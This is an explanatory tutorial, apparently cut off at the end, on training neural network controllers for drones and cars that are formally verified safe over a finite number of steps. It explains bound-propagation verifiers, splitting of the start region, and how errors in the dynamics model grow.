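# Training neural controllers that are verified safe over a finite horizon

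## What it means to verify a learned controller for K steps

In verified safe reinforcement learning, researchers train a neural network to control a machine and try to prove mathematically that it will keep the machine out of danger. The training methods come from reinforcement learning. The proof methods come from formal verification, a branch of computer science concerned with proving that a program behaves correctly on all inputs, whereas testing covers only some. In the finite-horizon version of the problem, the proof covers a fixed number of time steps, K, from every starting state in a chosen region.

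Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, introduce the problem with a drone that must pass a series of obstacles and reach a goal as fast as it can. Getting past the obstacles takes 50 steps. They want to guarantee that the drone hits nothing during those 50 steps and never tilts beyond a set angle, wherever in the start region it begins. They call their method VSRL, for verified safe reinforcement learning.

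### The closed loop and its training

The state is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one instant. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves only in a vertical plane, Wu and colleagues use six: two for position, one for tilt, and three for the rates at which those change. An action is the command for one step, here a pair of motor thrusts, clipped to a range that the motors can deliver. The controller $\pi_\theta$ is a neural network with weights θ that maps the current state to an action; much of the literature calls it a policy. A second network, the neural dynamics model F, predicts the next state from the current state and action. Run together, the two form the closed loop:

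$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, \pi_\theta(s_t)).$$

Nothing in this loop is random, so each start state leads to exactly one trajectory.

The start region $S_0$ is usually a box. In the planar quadrotor task, the horizontal position starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and the other five state variables start between −0.1 and 0.1. The drone must never enter the unsafe set, which consists of positions inside any of five rectangular obstacles, heights below a floor, and tilts of more than 60 degrees. In some tasks the obstacles move along known paths, so the unsafe set changes from step to step. All other states make up $S_{\text{safe}}$, which must contain the start region. Wu and colleagues assume they know F exactly, but a proof about this loop applies to a physical drone only as far as F matches that drone.

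Reinforcement learning finds the weights θ by trial and error. A training program runs the controller in simulation, scores every step with a reward, and shifts the weights towards behaviour that earned more reward. For the quadrotor, the reward rises as the drone gets closer to its goal. The program tries to maximise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, averaged over start states. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor γ below 1. The reward ignores safety unless the designer includes it, for example as a penalty for crashing. Even with a penalty, training can favour a controller that sometimes crashes, if the reward it gains by cutting corners to save time outweighs the penalties.

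### Why a limit on expected cost is an average-case promise

A constrained Markov decision process represents safety separately from reward, using one or more cost functions $C_i$, each with a limit $d_i$. The task is to find the controller with the highest expected return among those whose expected cumulative costs stay within the limits. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the framework to Altman's 1999 work and attribute its popularity to convenience. The cost has the same form as the reward, so a training program can combine the two in a weighted sum and use standard reinforcement learning methods.

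A limit on expected cost constrains only an average over start states and, where the system is random, over everything that happens afterwards. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step in the unsafe set and the limit is 0.5 per episode (one complete run). One controller crashes in 1% of episodes and then stays inside the obstacle for 50 steps. Another clips an obstacle for a single step in 50% of episodes. Both have an expected cost of 0.5 and satisfy the constraint, even though the second is 50 times as likely to collide.

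Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting the probability of a collision during an episode is not equivalent to limiting expected cumulative cost. Wachi and colleagues note, however, that the probability of ever entering the unsafe set is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that number to 0.5 also keeps the collision probability at or below one half. Discounting weakens this guarantee, because with γ = 0.99 an unsafe step at time 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total.

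In theory, if costs are never negative, limiting the expected cost to zero means that violations must have probability zero. *FISAR* (2020) uses this kind of construction to turn a constraint on every individual state and action into a cumulative cost with limit zero. Wu and colleagues also set all their limits to zero, for simplicity. It is hard to check that a controller meets this limit, because a training program estimates the expected cost from the runs it has made. An estimate of zero means that none of those runs failed, but it doesn't show whether runs from other start states would be safe.

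### The problem in symbols

Wu and colleagues therefore keep the cost constraint and set a second, stricter one beside it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_\theta\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i \quad\text{for every } i \quad\text{(met empirically)},\\
& s_t\in S_{\text{safe}} \quad\text{for every } t=1,\dots,K \text{ and every } s_0\in S_0 \quad\text{(proved)},\\
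& a_t=\pi_\theta(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The cost constraint covers the whole infinite trajectory, but training meets it only in the sense that sampled runs look safe. The constraint on $s_t$ covers only the steps up to K, and a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, has to prove that it holds for every start state in $S_0$. The aim is to make both K and $S_0$ large while keeping the return high. Without the reward, the problem could become pointless, since a drone that hovers where it started may be easy to verify but is useless.

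The proof has to cover every step up to K. F describes how thrust, tilt and gravity move the drone but does not include the obstacles, so a simulated trajectory can pass through a wall. A check of step 50 alone would pass a drone that had flown through an obstacle at step 30. Covering every step complicates training, because each weight update changes the whole trajectory, including steps already proved safe in an earlier round. Wu and colleagues therefore store the start regions that came close to violating safety at earlier steps and train on them again later.

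Even the full constraint covers only the states the model computes at each step, not the drone's motion between steps. The narrowest fixed obstacles in the planar task are 0.1 units wide. With steps of 0.02 seconds, a drone would need a speed of 5 units a second to cross one completely between two checks, but it could clip a corner undetected at a much lower speed.

A good deal of work on verifying learned controllers proves something narrower. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which examines one decision in isolation, from multi-step verification, which examines the closed loop. In its step-wise example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the property is that the controller never picks "forward", whatever small errors the sensors make. Verifying this requires no model of the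 robot's motion. But a controller can pass such a check at every step and still drift into a collision, because small errors compound over a long run. The K-step property is a multi-step property, so verifying it requires F.

### Sampled runs, K-step proofs and proofs for all time

"The controller is safe" can mean that nobody has seen it fail, that it cannot fail within K steps, or that it can never fail.

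For the empirical claim, Wu and colleagues draw ten million start points from $S_0$ and run the loop from each, both for K steps and for a full episode of 500. If no run fails, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate for points drawn the same way is below about three in ten million. This is strong evidence about typical starts, but weaker evidence about all starts than the number suggests, because states have many dimensions. A quadrotor free to move in three dimensions has a state of 12 numbers, and a grid of ten million points would have fewer than four along each axis, so a thin region of bad starts could easily lie between them. Marzari and colleagues likewise hold that empirical validation alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions.

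A K-step proof covers every one of the infinitely many states in $S_0$, but only up to step K. A drone that is verified safe for K steps can still be very close to a wall at step K and flying straight at it. Wu and colleagues describe how a controller trained for k steps can leave the machine near the unsafe region and moving towards it, so that verification of step k + 1 fails. A sampled run of 500 steps gives evidence about the steps after K but doesn't cover every starting state, so neither the run nor the proof implies the other.

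The unlimited claim replaces "for every t up to K" with "for every t ≥ 0". No one can establish it by following the trajectory, which never ends, so the usual route is forward invariance. A set I is forward invariant if a system that starts in I never leaves it. For the closed loop this comes down to a condition on a single step:

$$F(s,\pi_\theta(s))\in I \quad\text{for every } s\in I.$$

If I contains the start region and no unsafe state, the system stays safe for all time by induction, because whenever the state is in I, it is still in I one step later.

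Checking that a set I is invariant involves only one step, which is far less to check than fifty, but I must first be found. Unlike the start region, which is given, I must exclude every state from which the controller will later fail. For a drone, these include states where it is clear of obstacles but moving too fast to turn away. Wu and colleagues say that forward invariance has proved extremely hard to use beyond the simplest dynamics. Following the start region forward for K steps requires no invariant set, and it suits existing verification tools whose output a training program can differentiate and so improve by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues call finite-step verification the more pragmatic choice but concede that its guarantee is clearly weaker.

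They defend the choice by pointing out that their controllers completed entire episodes without a violation, far beyond the K steps they had proved safe. That is good reason to think the controllers did not merely delay crashes until step K + 1, but the episodes are only samples and do not extend the proof past step K.

### What "verified" and "not verified" mean

The reachable set at step k consists of every state that the closed loop can be in after k steps when it starts in $S_0$. For neural networks, this set is generally too complicated to compute exactly, so the verifier computes an over-approximation, usually a box, by passing ranges of values through the layers of both networks. The over-approximation is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be larger.

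The box at step k contains every state the system can reach at that step. If the box does not touch the unsafe set, none of those states is unsafe, and step k is proved safe. The controller is verified for K steps when this holds for every k from 1 to K. The proof is still valid if the boxes are loose, meaning that they also contain states the system cannot reach.

If the box touches the unsafe set, the check is inconclusive. Suppose an obstacle occupies positions 1.0 to 1.2 along a corridor, and a drone's true positions after 20 steps range from 0.4 to 0.9. A box from 0.3 to 0.95 proves that step safe. A looser box from 0.2 to 1.05 overlaps the obstacle, although no trajectory reaches it. A worse controller, with true positions from 0.4 to 1.02, could produce the same loose box, even though some of its start states lead to a collision. Marzari and colleagues write that conservative bounds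 can be too coarse to either certify or refute a property, and that they grow more conservative as the horizon lengthens.

One start state whose simulated trajectory enters the unsafe set is enough to refute safety. A box that lies wholly inside the unsafe set also refutes it, because every reachable state is then unsafe. If the analysis gives neither a proof nor a refutation, the result is "undecided". A finer analysis, such as dividing the start region into small cells and bounding each one separately, may resolve this, as may more training.

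In the VSRL pseudocode, verification splits the start region into a verified safe part and a part labelled "unsafe", which more accurately means "not verified" because it includes every cell for which the proof did not go through. Similarly, a result of 99% verified means that the proof holds for 99% of the region, while starts in the remaining 1% may or may not be safe.

### From steps to seconds

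The designer of a simulation chooses how long a step lasts. Wu and colleagues use 0.02 seconds in both their planar and three-dimensional quadrotor tasks, so 50 steps are one second of flight and a full episode of 500 steps is ten seconds. They give no step length for their two driving tasks, so the horizons proved there cannot be converted to seconds. Halving the step doubles K for the same flight time, so values of K from different papers can be compared only if both step lengths are known. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, the proof covers 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, in which a drone moving at one metre a second travels 30 centimetres.

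## Bounding the states a neural control loop can reach

How many steps a verifier can prove safe depends on how closely its boxes fit the true reachable sets, and that fit depends on how it passes ranges of values through the two networks. In the VSRL tasks, the dynamics model alternates linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs using fixed weights, with activation functions, which apply a nonlinear function to each sum. Wu and colleagues use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$.

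A loop with a single state variable is enough to show how the methods differ. Let x be a drone's distance from the centre line of a corridor, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step the controller moves the drone by π(x):

$$x' = x + \pi(x), \qquad \pi(x) = -0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

The second ReLU is zero when x is positive and the first is zero when x is negative, so the action is −0.5x in both cases. The controller therefore halves the drone's distance from the centre at every step. From the start region [−1, 1], the true next set is [−0.5, 0.5], and after five steps the drone is within about 0.03 of the centre.

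### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces every number in the calculation with a range. To add two ranges, a program adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends, and a ReLU raises any negative end to zero. If x lies in [−1, 1], each ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], so the action lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding that to x gives a next state in [−1.5, 1.5], three times as wide as the true set.

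The drone could reach the upper end, 1.5, only if the controller pushed it 0.5 to the right from x = 1, but at x = 1 this controller pushes it 0.5 to the left. The intervals record the ranges of x and the action but not how the action depends on x, so adding them pairs the worst state with the worst action even though the two never occur together.

The interval bound also gets looser as the controller gets stronger. If the controller removed a fraction g of the distance at each step, the true half-width would shrink by a factor of 1 − g, while the interval bound would grow by a factor of 1 + g. The bound is smallest at g = 0, where the controller does nothing, so training this controller to minimise its interval bounds would push g towards 0.

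The error compounds over several steps. The second step starts from [−1.5, 1.5] and ends at [−2.25, 2.25]. After five steps the half-width is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, while the true half-width is about 0.03. If the unsafe set began two units from the centre, interval bounds could prove only the first step safe, although the drone never moves further from the centre than where it started.

In many realistic control loops, the current state affects the next state both directly and through a network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial, opens with a dynamics model of this kind, in which the next state is the current state plus 0.1 times the output of a network. Interval arithmetic bounds these two contributions as if they were unrelated, but it takes little computation, needing only two numbers per neuron and a single forward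 pass.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation tracks how each output depends on the start state by bounding the output between two linear functions of that state. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). An earlier method, Fast-Lin, relied on the shape of the ReLU, and CROWN extended the approach to other activation functions.

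A linear layer needs no approximation, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. A ReLU needs none either if its input has the same sign throughout the range. When the input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 keeps it on or below the graph.

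In the corridor example the range is [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies between αx and (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) lies between −αx and (1 − x)/2. To find an upper bound on x′, we work backwards from the formula for x′. The first ReLU enters with a negative weight, so x′ is largest when that ReLU is smallest, and we replace it with its lower line. The second ReLU enters with a positive weight, so we replace it with its upper line:

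$$x' \;\le\; x - 0.5\,\alpha x + 0.25\,(1-x) \;=\; (0.75-0.5\alpha)\,x + 0.25.$$

On [−1, 1] the right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α, and the lower bound is the negative of this value. A slope of 0 gives [−1, 1], a slope of 0.5 gives [−0.75, 0.75], and a slope of 1 gives [−0.5, 0.5], which is the true set. Even the loosest of these is tighter than the interval result, because the terms in x partly cancel before we substitute the range.

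| Method | Box after one step | Half-width after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.03 |
| Intervals | [−1.5, 1.5] | 7.6 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0.5 | [−0.75, 0.75] | 0.24 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.03 |

For a deeper network, the program repeats the substitution layer by layer. It starts at the output, replaces each ReLU with the upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight, multiplies through the linear layer before it, and continues until the expression depends only on the start state. Li and colleagues compare this with backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, and say one pass takes about as long.

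More than one pass is needed because the lines for a ReLU depend on its input range [l, u], which the program must find first. According to Li and colleagues, the simplest tight method is to run the same backward procedure on the part of the network that ends at that neuron. In a closed loop, neurons at step 50 then need passes through all 50 steps, and those at step 49 need passes through 49. The work for K steps therefore grows roughly with the square of K, while intervals need work proportional to K.

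### Choosing the slopes

One way to pick α is to leave as little space as possible between the two lines. The area between them is

$$\tfrac12\big[\,u(u-l) - \alpha\,(u^2-l^2)\,\big],$$

which favours a slope of 1 when the range extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 when it extends further below. On [−1, 1] the area is 1 whatever the slope, so this rule has no preference, yet the final box is twice as wide with slope 0 as with slope 1. The best slope depends on what the rest of the loop does with the neuron's output.

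alpha-CROWN therefore tunes the slopes against the final bound. The program computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to every slope, moves each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and clips it to between 0 and 1. In the example the upper bound is 1 − 0.5α, so its derivative is −0.5 everywhere and the tuning raises α until it reaches 1. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, which means that the program can stop early and still have a proof. The upper and lower bounds can also use different slopes for the same neuron.

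The library auto_LiRPA propagates linear bounds through any function written as a computation graph of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. The verifier alpha,beta-CROWN builds on it, and Wu and colleagues use the two together. The bounds are differentiable with respect to both the slopes and the controller's weights, so training can tighten the bounds by changing the controller.

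### One step at a time or several together

A verifier can enclose the reachable set in a box after every step and start the next step from that box. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, call this concrete reachability analysis. They call the analysis symbolic when it treats several steps as one function and bounds them together.

The difference appears once there are two state variables. Suppose each step rotates the point (x, y) by 45 degrees about the origin, and the start region is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one step the square has become a diamond, and the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes has a half-width of about 1.41. The next step rotates that larger box, including corners that no trajectory reaches. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed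 box has a half-width of 16. Each one-step bound was the tightest possible box, so all the error came from using boxes, which discard the relation between x and y.

Linear bounds on all eight steps together would give the original square exactly, since eight successive rotations are still a linear function. With ReLUs in the loop, Wu and colleagues point out that composing more steps makes a deeper network, whose bounds loosen unless the verifier also splits more. Memory use rises too, so during training they bound long horizons in segments of several steps.

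### Splitting the start region

Splitting the start region into cells tightens both kinds of bound. If we split the corridor at x = 0, each ReLU's input has a constant sign in each half, so the ReLU is linear there and needs no relaxation. The linear bounds become exact for any α: [0, 1] leads to [0, 0.5], and [−1, 0] leads to [−0.5, 0]. The interval bounds tighten more slowly. Two cells shrink the interval result from [−1.5, 1.5] to [−1, 1], and getting within 0.01 of the true set takes a hundred cells.

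Splitting the set of starting states also allows some safety proofs that tighter bounds alone cannot. Suppose a drone that starts on the left passes an obstacle on the left, and one that starts on the right passes it on the right. Every trajectory is safe, but any single box that contains all the drone's positions also contains the obstacle. The verifier can prove safety only if it treats the two groups of starting states separately.

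Li and colleagues call the procedure branch and bound. The program keeps a list of cells where the property is still unproved and computes bounds for each. It drops the cells where the bounds prove the property, halves the rest, and puts the halves back on the list. If the list empties, the property holds on the whole region. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of cells at once, so the program can quickly prove the property on large, easy areas and spend its time near the obstacles.

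A program can also split on a single ReLU inside the network, treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases so that the ReLU is linear in each. The start states that give a hidden neuron a positive input rarely form a box, but bound propagation minimises over boxes. beta-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, adds the condition on the input's sign to the minimisation through a multiplier β ≥ 0.

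The corridor shows how this works. Take the case x ≥ 0, where x′ = 0.5x, and suppose the program still searches the whole of [−1, 1] for the minimum. It finds −0.5, as though it had never split. But wherever x ≥ 0, subtracting βx can only lower the value, so

$$x' \;\ge\; 0.5x-\beta x \qquad\text{for every } x\ge 0.$$

The minimum of the right-hand side over [−1, 1] is −|0.5 − β|. At β = 0.5 it reaches zero, the true minimum for this case. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the program can tune β by gradient steps, as it does α. In one dimension it would be easier to shrink the box to [0, 1], but the multiplier is useful for conditions on hidden neurons, which mix many inputs. For control problems, which often have few state variables, Li and colleagues concentrate on splitting the start region.

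### How the number of cells grows

Halving every side of a box produces two cells in one dimension and 4,096 in twelve. For each task, Wu and colleagues limit how finely branch and bound may divide the start region. The table gives the number of cells a full grid would have at that limit. The counts show how quickly uniform splitting becomes infeasible, though Wu and colleagues did not run such grids, and branch and bound refines only the cells that need it.

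| Task | State variables | Finest cell width | Cells in a full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 0.025 | 12,800 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 0.025 | 102,400 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.0125 | 84 million |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 0.00625 | about 10¹⁶ |

The 3D quadrotor's start region is one unit long in one position coordinate and 0.2 units in each of the other two. Dividing only the three positions into cells 0.00625 wide gives 160 × 32 × 32 = 163,840 cells. The other nine variables each span 0.1 units, or 16 cells, so including them multiplies the total by 16⁹, nearly 69 billion. A computer that bounded a million cells a second would finish the position cells in a fraction of a second but would need about 350 years for the full grid.

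The verifier therefore has to choose which dimensions to split. Wu and colleagues define a safety cost that is zero when a box misses the unsafe set and positive when the two overlap. They bound the loop up to a chosen step and differentiate the cost with respect to the half-width of the start region in each dimension. They split the dimensions with the largest gradients first, because shrinking those should reduce the cost most. They also prioritize variables that appear in the safety constraints, which for a drone are location and angle, and they stop splitting when the grid reaches a fixed number of cells.

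Li and colleagues describe a similar rule that multiplies the slope of the linear bound in each dimension by the cell's width in that dimension, then splits where the product is largest. The two rules can choose different dimensions. Suppose a drone's position after two seconds is its start position plus twice its start speed, and the start region has a half-width of 0.5 in position and 0.1 in speed. The gradient is 1 for position and 2 for speed, so a rule based on the gradient alone would split speed. That would reduce the half-width of the predicted position by 0.1 in each cell, while splitting position, as Li and colleagues' rule would, reduces it by 0.25. In the quadrotor tasks, one position coordinate has a far wider start range than the other variables, so Wu and colleagues' extra priority for location probably matters a good deal.

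### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A box is the simplest set to compute with, but it can't represent a slanted shape. A zonotope can. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point

$$c+\varepsilon_1 g_1+\dots+\varepsilon_m g_m, \qquad -1\le\varepsilon_i\le 1.$$

A program can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and generators, so the rotating square that grew to 16 as a box stays the right size as a zonotope. ReLUs still introduce error. The usual treatment encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a generator for the gap. On [−1, 1] the lines are 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and the corridor example gives [−0.75, 0.75], the same as linear bounds with slope 0.5. Zonotopes don't allow the lower line to be tilted as it is in alpha-CROWN. The number of generators also grows, because each ReLU whose input can have either sign adds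 one at every step, until the program merges some of them and accepts a looser set. Some researchers also train controllers against zonotope bounds.

A Taylor model represents a function as a polynomial plus an interval that is certain to contain the error. The polynomial can follow curved relationships, so Taylor models are well suited to physical equations of motion in continuous time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how to advance a Taylor model over a short time step. The program approximates the solution by a polynomial, guesses an error interval, and puts both through the equations of motion once more. The enclosure is valid if the resulting error fits inside the guess; otherwise, the program widens the guess and tries again. The enclosure covers every instant within the time step, so it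 would include a collision that happens between two checks, such as a drone clipping a corner. The drawback is that the number of terms grows quickly with the number of variables. A general cubic polynomial has 455 terms in 12 variables and 67,525 in 72.

Shen and Chou find Taylor models less suitable for neural networks. Higher-order ones take a lot of computation to propagate through a large network, and linear ones relax each layer without considering the layers after it, so the errors accumulate. CROWN works backwards from the output and often gives much tighter bounds. Their tool, DiffReach, uses Taylor models for the equations of motion and CROWN for the networks. It limits the polynomials to linear terms and a few quadratic ones, so their size grows only with the square of the dimension. In VSRL, the dynamics model is also a neural network and runs in discrete time, so CROWN alone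 can bound the whole loop.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Every method so far works forwards from the start region, so its boxes are loosest at the end of the horizon. FABRIC, the strategy of Akinwande and colleagues, covers the last B steps by working backwards from the unsafe set. It computes all the states from which the loop could enter that set within B steps. If forward analysis shows that the first F steps are safe and that the box at step F does not overlap this backward set, then all F + B steps are safe.

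Suppose again that the unsafe set in the corridor begins two units from the centre. Interval analysis proved the first step safe, with a box of [−1.5, 1.5], but could not prove the second safe. Since the controller halves the drone's distance from the centre at each step, the drone can be unsafe at step 2 only if it is at least four units out at step 1. The box at step 1 extends only 1.5 units out, so both steps are safe. The set of states computed backward from the unsafe set must be an over-approximation, because omitting a state that leads to the unsafe set would invalidate the proof.

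Going backwards through a network is harder than going forwards, since many different states can lead to the same next state. Akinwande and colleagues search for the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states that could lead to the unsafe set. They first search the system's whole operating domain, over which the enclosures of the dynamics are very loose, and then search again with the resulting box as the domain. For an aircraft model with six state variables, this refinement reduced the volume of the backward box about 200-fold.

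Adding backward analysis saves time on some problems but not others. On a 50-step task with a simplified car, Akinwande and colleagues ran 47 steps forwards and three backwards. Their proofs that the car avoids the unsafe set took 260 to 409 seconds, depending on the controller's size, compared with 1,158 to 2,928 seconds for forward analysis alone. The ten-step aircraft proofs ran about 1.7 times as fast as with forward analysis alone. On an easy 20-step task with a cart, forward analysis took two or three seconds and FABRIC took six to nine. They chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand and leave automating it to future work. Their searches also run in a mixed-integer optimisation solver, which a training program cannot readily differentiate through, so the strategy looks more useful for checking a finished controller than for training one.

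### What current verifiers handle

alpha,beta-CROWN accepts far more than ReLU networks. Li and colleagues list arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, several smooth activation functions, and the convolution and softmax operations of larger networks. For a sine the program uses tangents and secants in place of the ReLU's two lines, and for a product of two variables it uses a standard set of linear bounds known as McCormick envelopes. A planar quadrotor's acceleration is its thrust multiplied by the sine or cosine of its tilt, so the verifier can bound such equations without a neural network standing in for them.

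The verifier also accepts properties that combine conditions with "and" and "or", which obstacle avoidance requires. A drone is clear of a rectangle if it is to the left, to the right, above or below it. Five obstacles over 50 steps make 250 such conditions, all of which must hold. For each cell, the verifier must prove that at least one of the alternatives holds. It first searches for a counterexample with gradient steps, then tries one round of bounds over the whole region, and starts splitting only if both are inconclusive. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

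The set of inputs must be a box. To handle a region with curved edges, such as the invariant sets that proofs for all time rely on, the user encloses it in a box and uses the verifier to prove that every state in the box either is outside the region or has the required property.

Shen and Chou describe several tools for dynamical systems as mainly designed to check a system offline, after training. These include CORA, JuliaReach and NNV, which handle nonlinear systems with neural controllers, and POLAR and CROWN-Reach, which combine Taylor models with bounds on the network. Two recent tools, immrax and GoTube, can supply gradients and run on graphics processors, but immrax relies on intervals and GoTube gives statistical guarantees. With DiffReach, Shen and Chou try to provide gradients, speed and formal guarantees together, and they report experiments with up to 72 state variables. That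 figure isn't directly comparable with the 12 variables of VSRL's 3D quadrotor, because the width of the start set affects the difficulty as much as the number of dimensions does. Shen and Chou bound the uncertainty around a robot's estimated current state, whereas VSRL has to cover a whole region of possible starting states.

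## Choosing the dynamics model and allowing for its errors

The bounds in the previous section apply to the dynamics model F, so what we can conclude from them about a machine depends on how F was made and how accurate it is. Engineers usually obtain F in one of two ways. If they know the equations of motion, they can sample many states and actions, compute the next state for each, and train a network to reproduce the results. If they don't, they record the machine in operation and train the network on the logged states, actions and next states.

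Wu and colleagues model the dynamics with equations. Their driving tasks use the bicycle model, which represents a car by one front wheel and one rear wheel, and their quadrotor tasks follow a set-up that Dai and colleagues published in 2021. With equations, a program can sample any state, including ones that would be dangerous to visit. A network trained on logs has data only from states the machine has been in, and it can be badly wrong elsewhere. A proof needs the model to be accurate in every state the controlled machine might reach, including any that were never recorded.

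### Why the models are small

All the VSRL models have two very small ReLU layers. The loop applies the model once per step, so verifying K steps means bounding K copies of the model in a row.

| Task | ReLUs in each layer | Verified horizon K | Model ReLUs over K steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 | 80 | 1,280 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 50 | 600 |
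| 3D quadrotor | 16 | 15 | 480 |

The controller's ReLUs add to these totals. One extra neuron in each layer of the planar quadrotor's model would add 100 ReLUs to the 50-step loop. A wider model tends to make the bounds looser as well as slower to compute, because the verifier's relaxation errors build up from step to step. Even with small models, training time rises steeply with the number of steps. When Wu and colleagues bounded the 3D quadrotor's whole loop at once, for a single cell of the start region, 20 training epochs took 31 seconds with five steps and 404 seconds with eight.

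Model size also matters when a program chooses safe actions while the machine is running. Mixed-integer programming can handle a ReLU network exactly by giving each undecided ReLU a yes-or-no variable. Hu, Lan and Liu (2024), in *Real-time safe control of neural network dynamic models with sound approximation*, replaced the ReLUs in the dynamics model with polynomial bounds and found safe actions 10 to 100 times faster than a mixed-integer program did.

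However, a small network fits the dynamics less accurately. The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so it can only approximate a curved function such as a quadrotor's sideways acceleration, which is its thrust multiplied by the sine of its tilt. For a smooth curve in one variable, doubling the number of pieces cuts the largest error to about a quarter, but functions of several variables need many more pieces. The designer therefore has to trade accuracy against tight bounds. Verification does not detect when the model is too crude, so a controller that is easy to verify on the model can still crash the real drone.

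### How a one-step error grows

Wu and colleagues treat F as exact, so their proof does not account for the difference between F and a real drone, or even between F and the equations it approximates.

To see how much that difference could matter, write G(s) = F(s, π(s)) for one step of the modelled loop and T(s) for one step of the real machine under the same controller. Suppose the two never differ by more than e in any state variable, and suppose one step of G stretches the difference between two states by at most a factor L. If $\delta_t$ is the gap between the real state $s_t$ and the predicted state $\hat s_t$, then

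$$\delta_{t+1}\;\le\;\|T(s_t)-G(s_t)\|+\|G(s_t)-G(\hat s_t)\|\;\le\; e+L\,\delta_t .$$

The first term is the new error from this step, and the second is the old error after stretching. If both start from the same state, $\delta_0=0$, and repeating the inequality K times gives

$$\delta_K\;\le\; e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{K-1})\;=\;e\,\frac{L^K-1}{L-1}.$$

When L = 1, the sum is Ke. If e = 0.001 and K = 50, the real drone can be up to 0.05 from its predicted position at step 50 with L = 1, and up to 0.21 away with L = 1.05. The larger distance is twice the width of the moving obstacles in the VSRL tasks. Over a full episode of 500 steps, L = 1.05 gives a useless bound of almost 800 million.

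To allow for an error of 0.21, the verifier would have to check that the predicted position stays at least that far from every obstacle, which in effect widens a 0.1-wide obstacle to 0.52. Even an allowance of 0.05 around each obstacle would close the gap between two of the planar quadrotor's fixed obstacles, which stand 0.1 apart.

L depends on the controller as well as the machine. The corridor controller from the previous section halves the difference between any two states at each step, so L = 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2e, however long the run. The error is harder to limit for a drone, because an error in speed causes a growing error in position.

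The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it uses a single worst-case factor for all directions. Suppose the controller makes no corrections, each step lasts 0.02 seconds, and each step adds an error of 0.001 to both position and speed. Equal errors in position and speed make the position error grow by 2% in one step, so L = 1.02 and the formula gives 0.085 after 50 steps. Adding up the errors directly gives a speed error of 0.05 and a position error of 0.0745. A verifier that tracks each variable separately can get these smaller figures.

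### Adding an error box at each step

The simplest way to allow for model error is to replace F(s, a) with F(s, a) + d, where d can be any vector whose entries lie between −e and e. If e bounds the error in each entry of the model's prediction, every trajectory of the real machine is also a trajectory of this disturbed model, so a proof that the disturbed model is safe also applies to the real machine.

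A verifier that bounds the state with a box after each step only has to widen that box by e in every direction. A verifier that bounds several steps together must treat each step's d as extra inputs, which adds 300 inputs over 50 steps for the planar quadrotor. Splitting the start region doesn't shrink the ranges of these inputs, so they limit how tight the final boxes can get.

Another option is to compute the closed loop's reachable set without errors, then enlarge it to account for them. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) does this for a network that imitates a safe controller. It uses a bound on the difference between the network's action and the original controller's to bound the distance between the two trajectories, then expands the reachable set by that distance. The error here comes from the controller,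 but the same reasoning applies to errors in a dynamics model.

Both options need a number for e, which tests on random states can only estimate.

### Proving an error limit over a whole region

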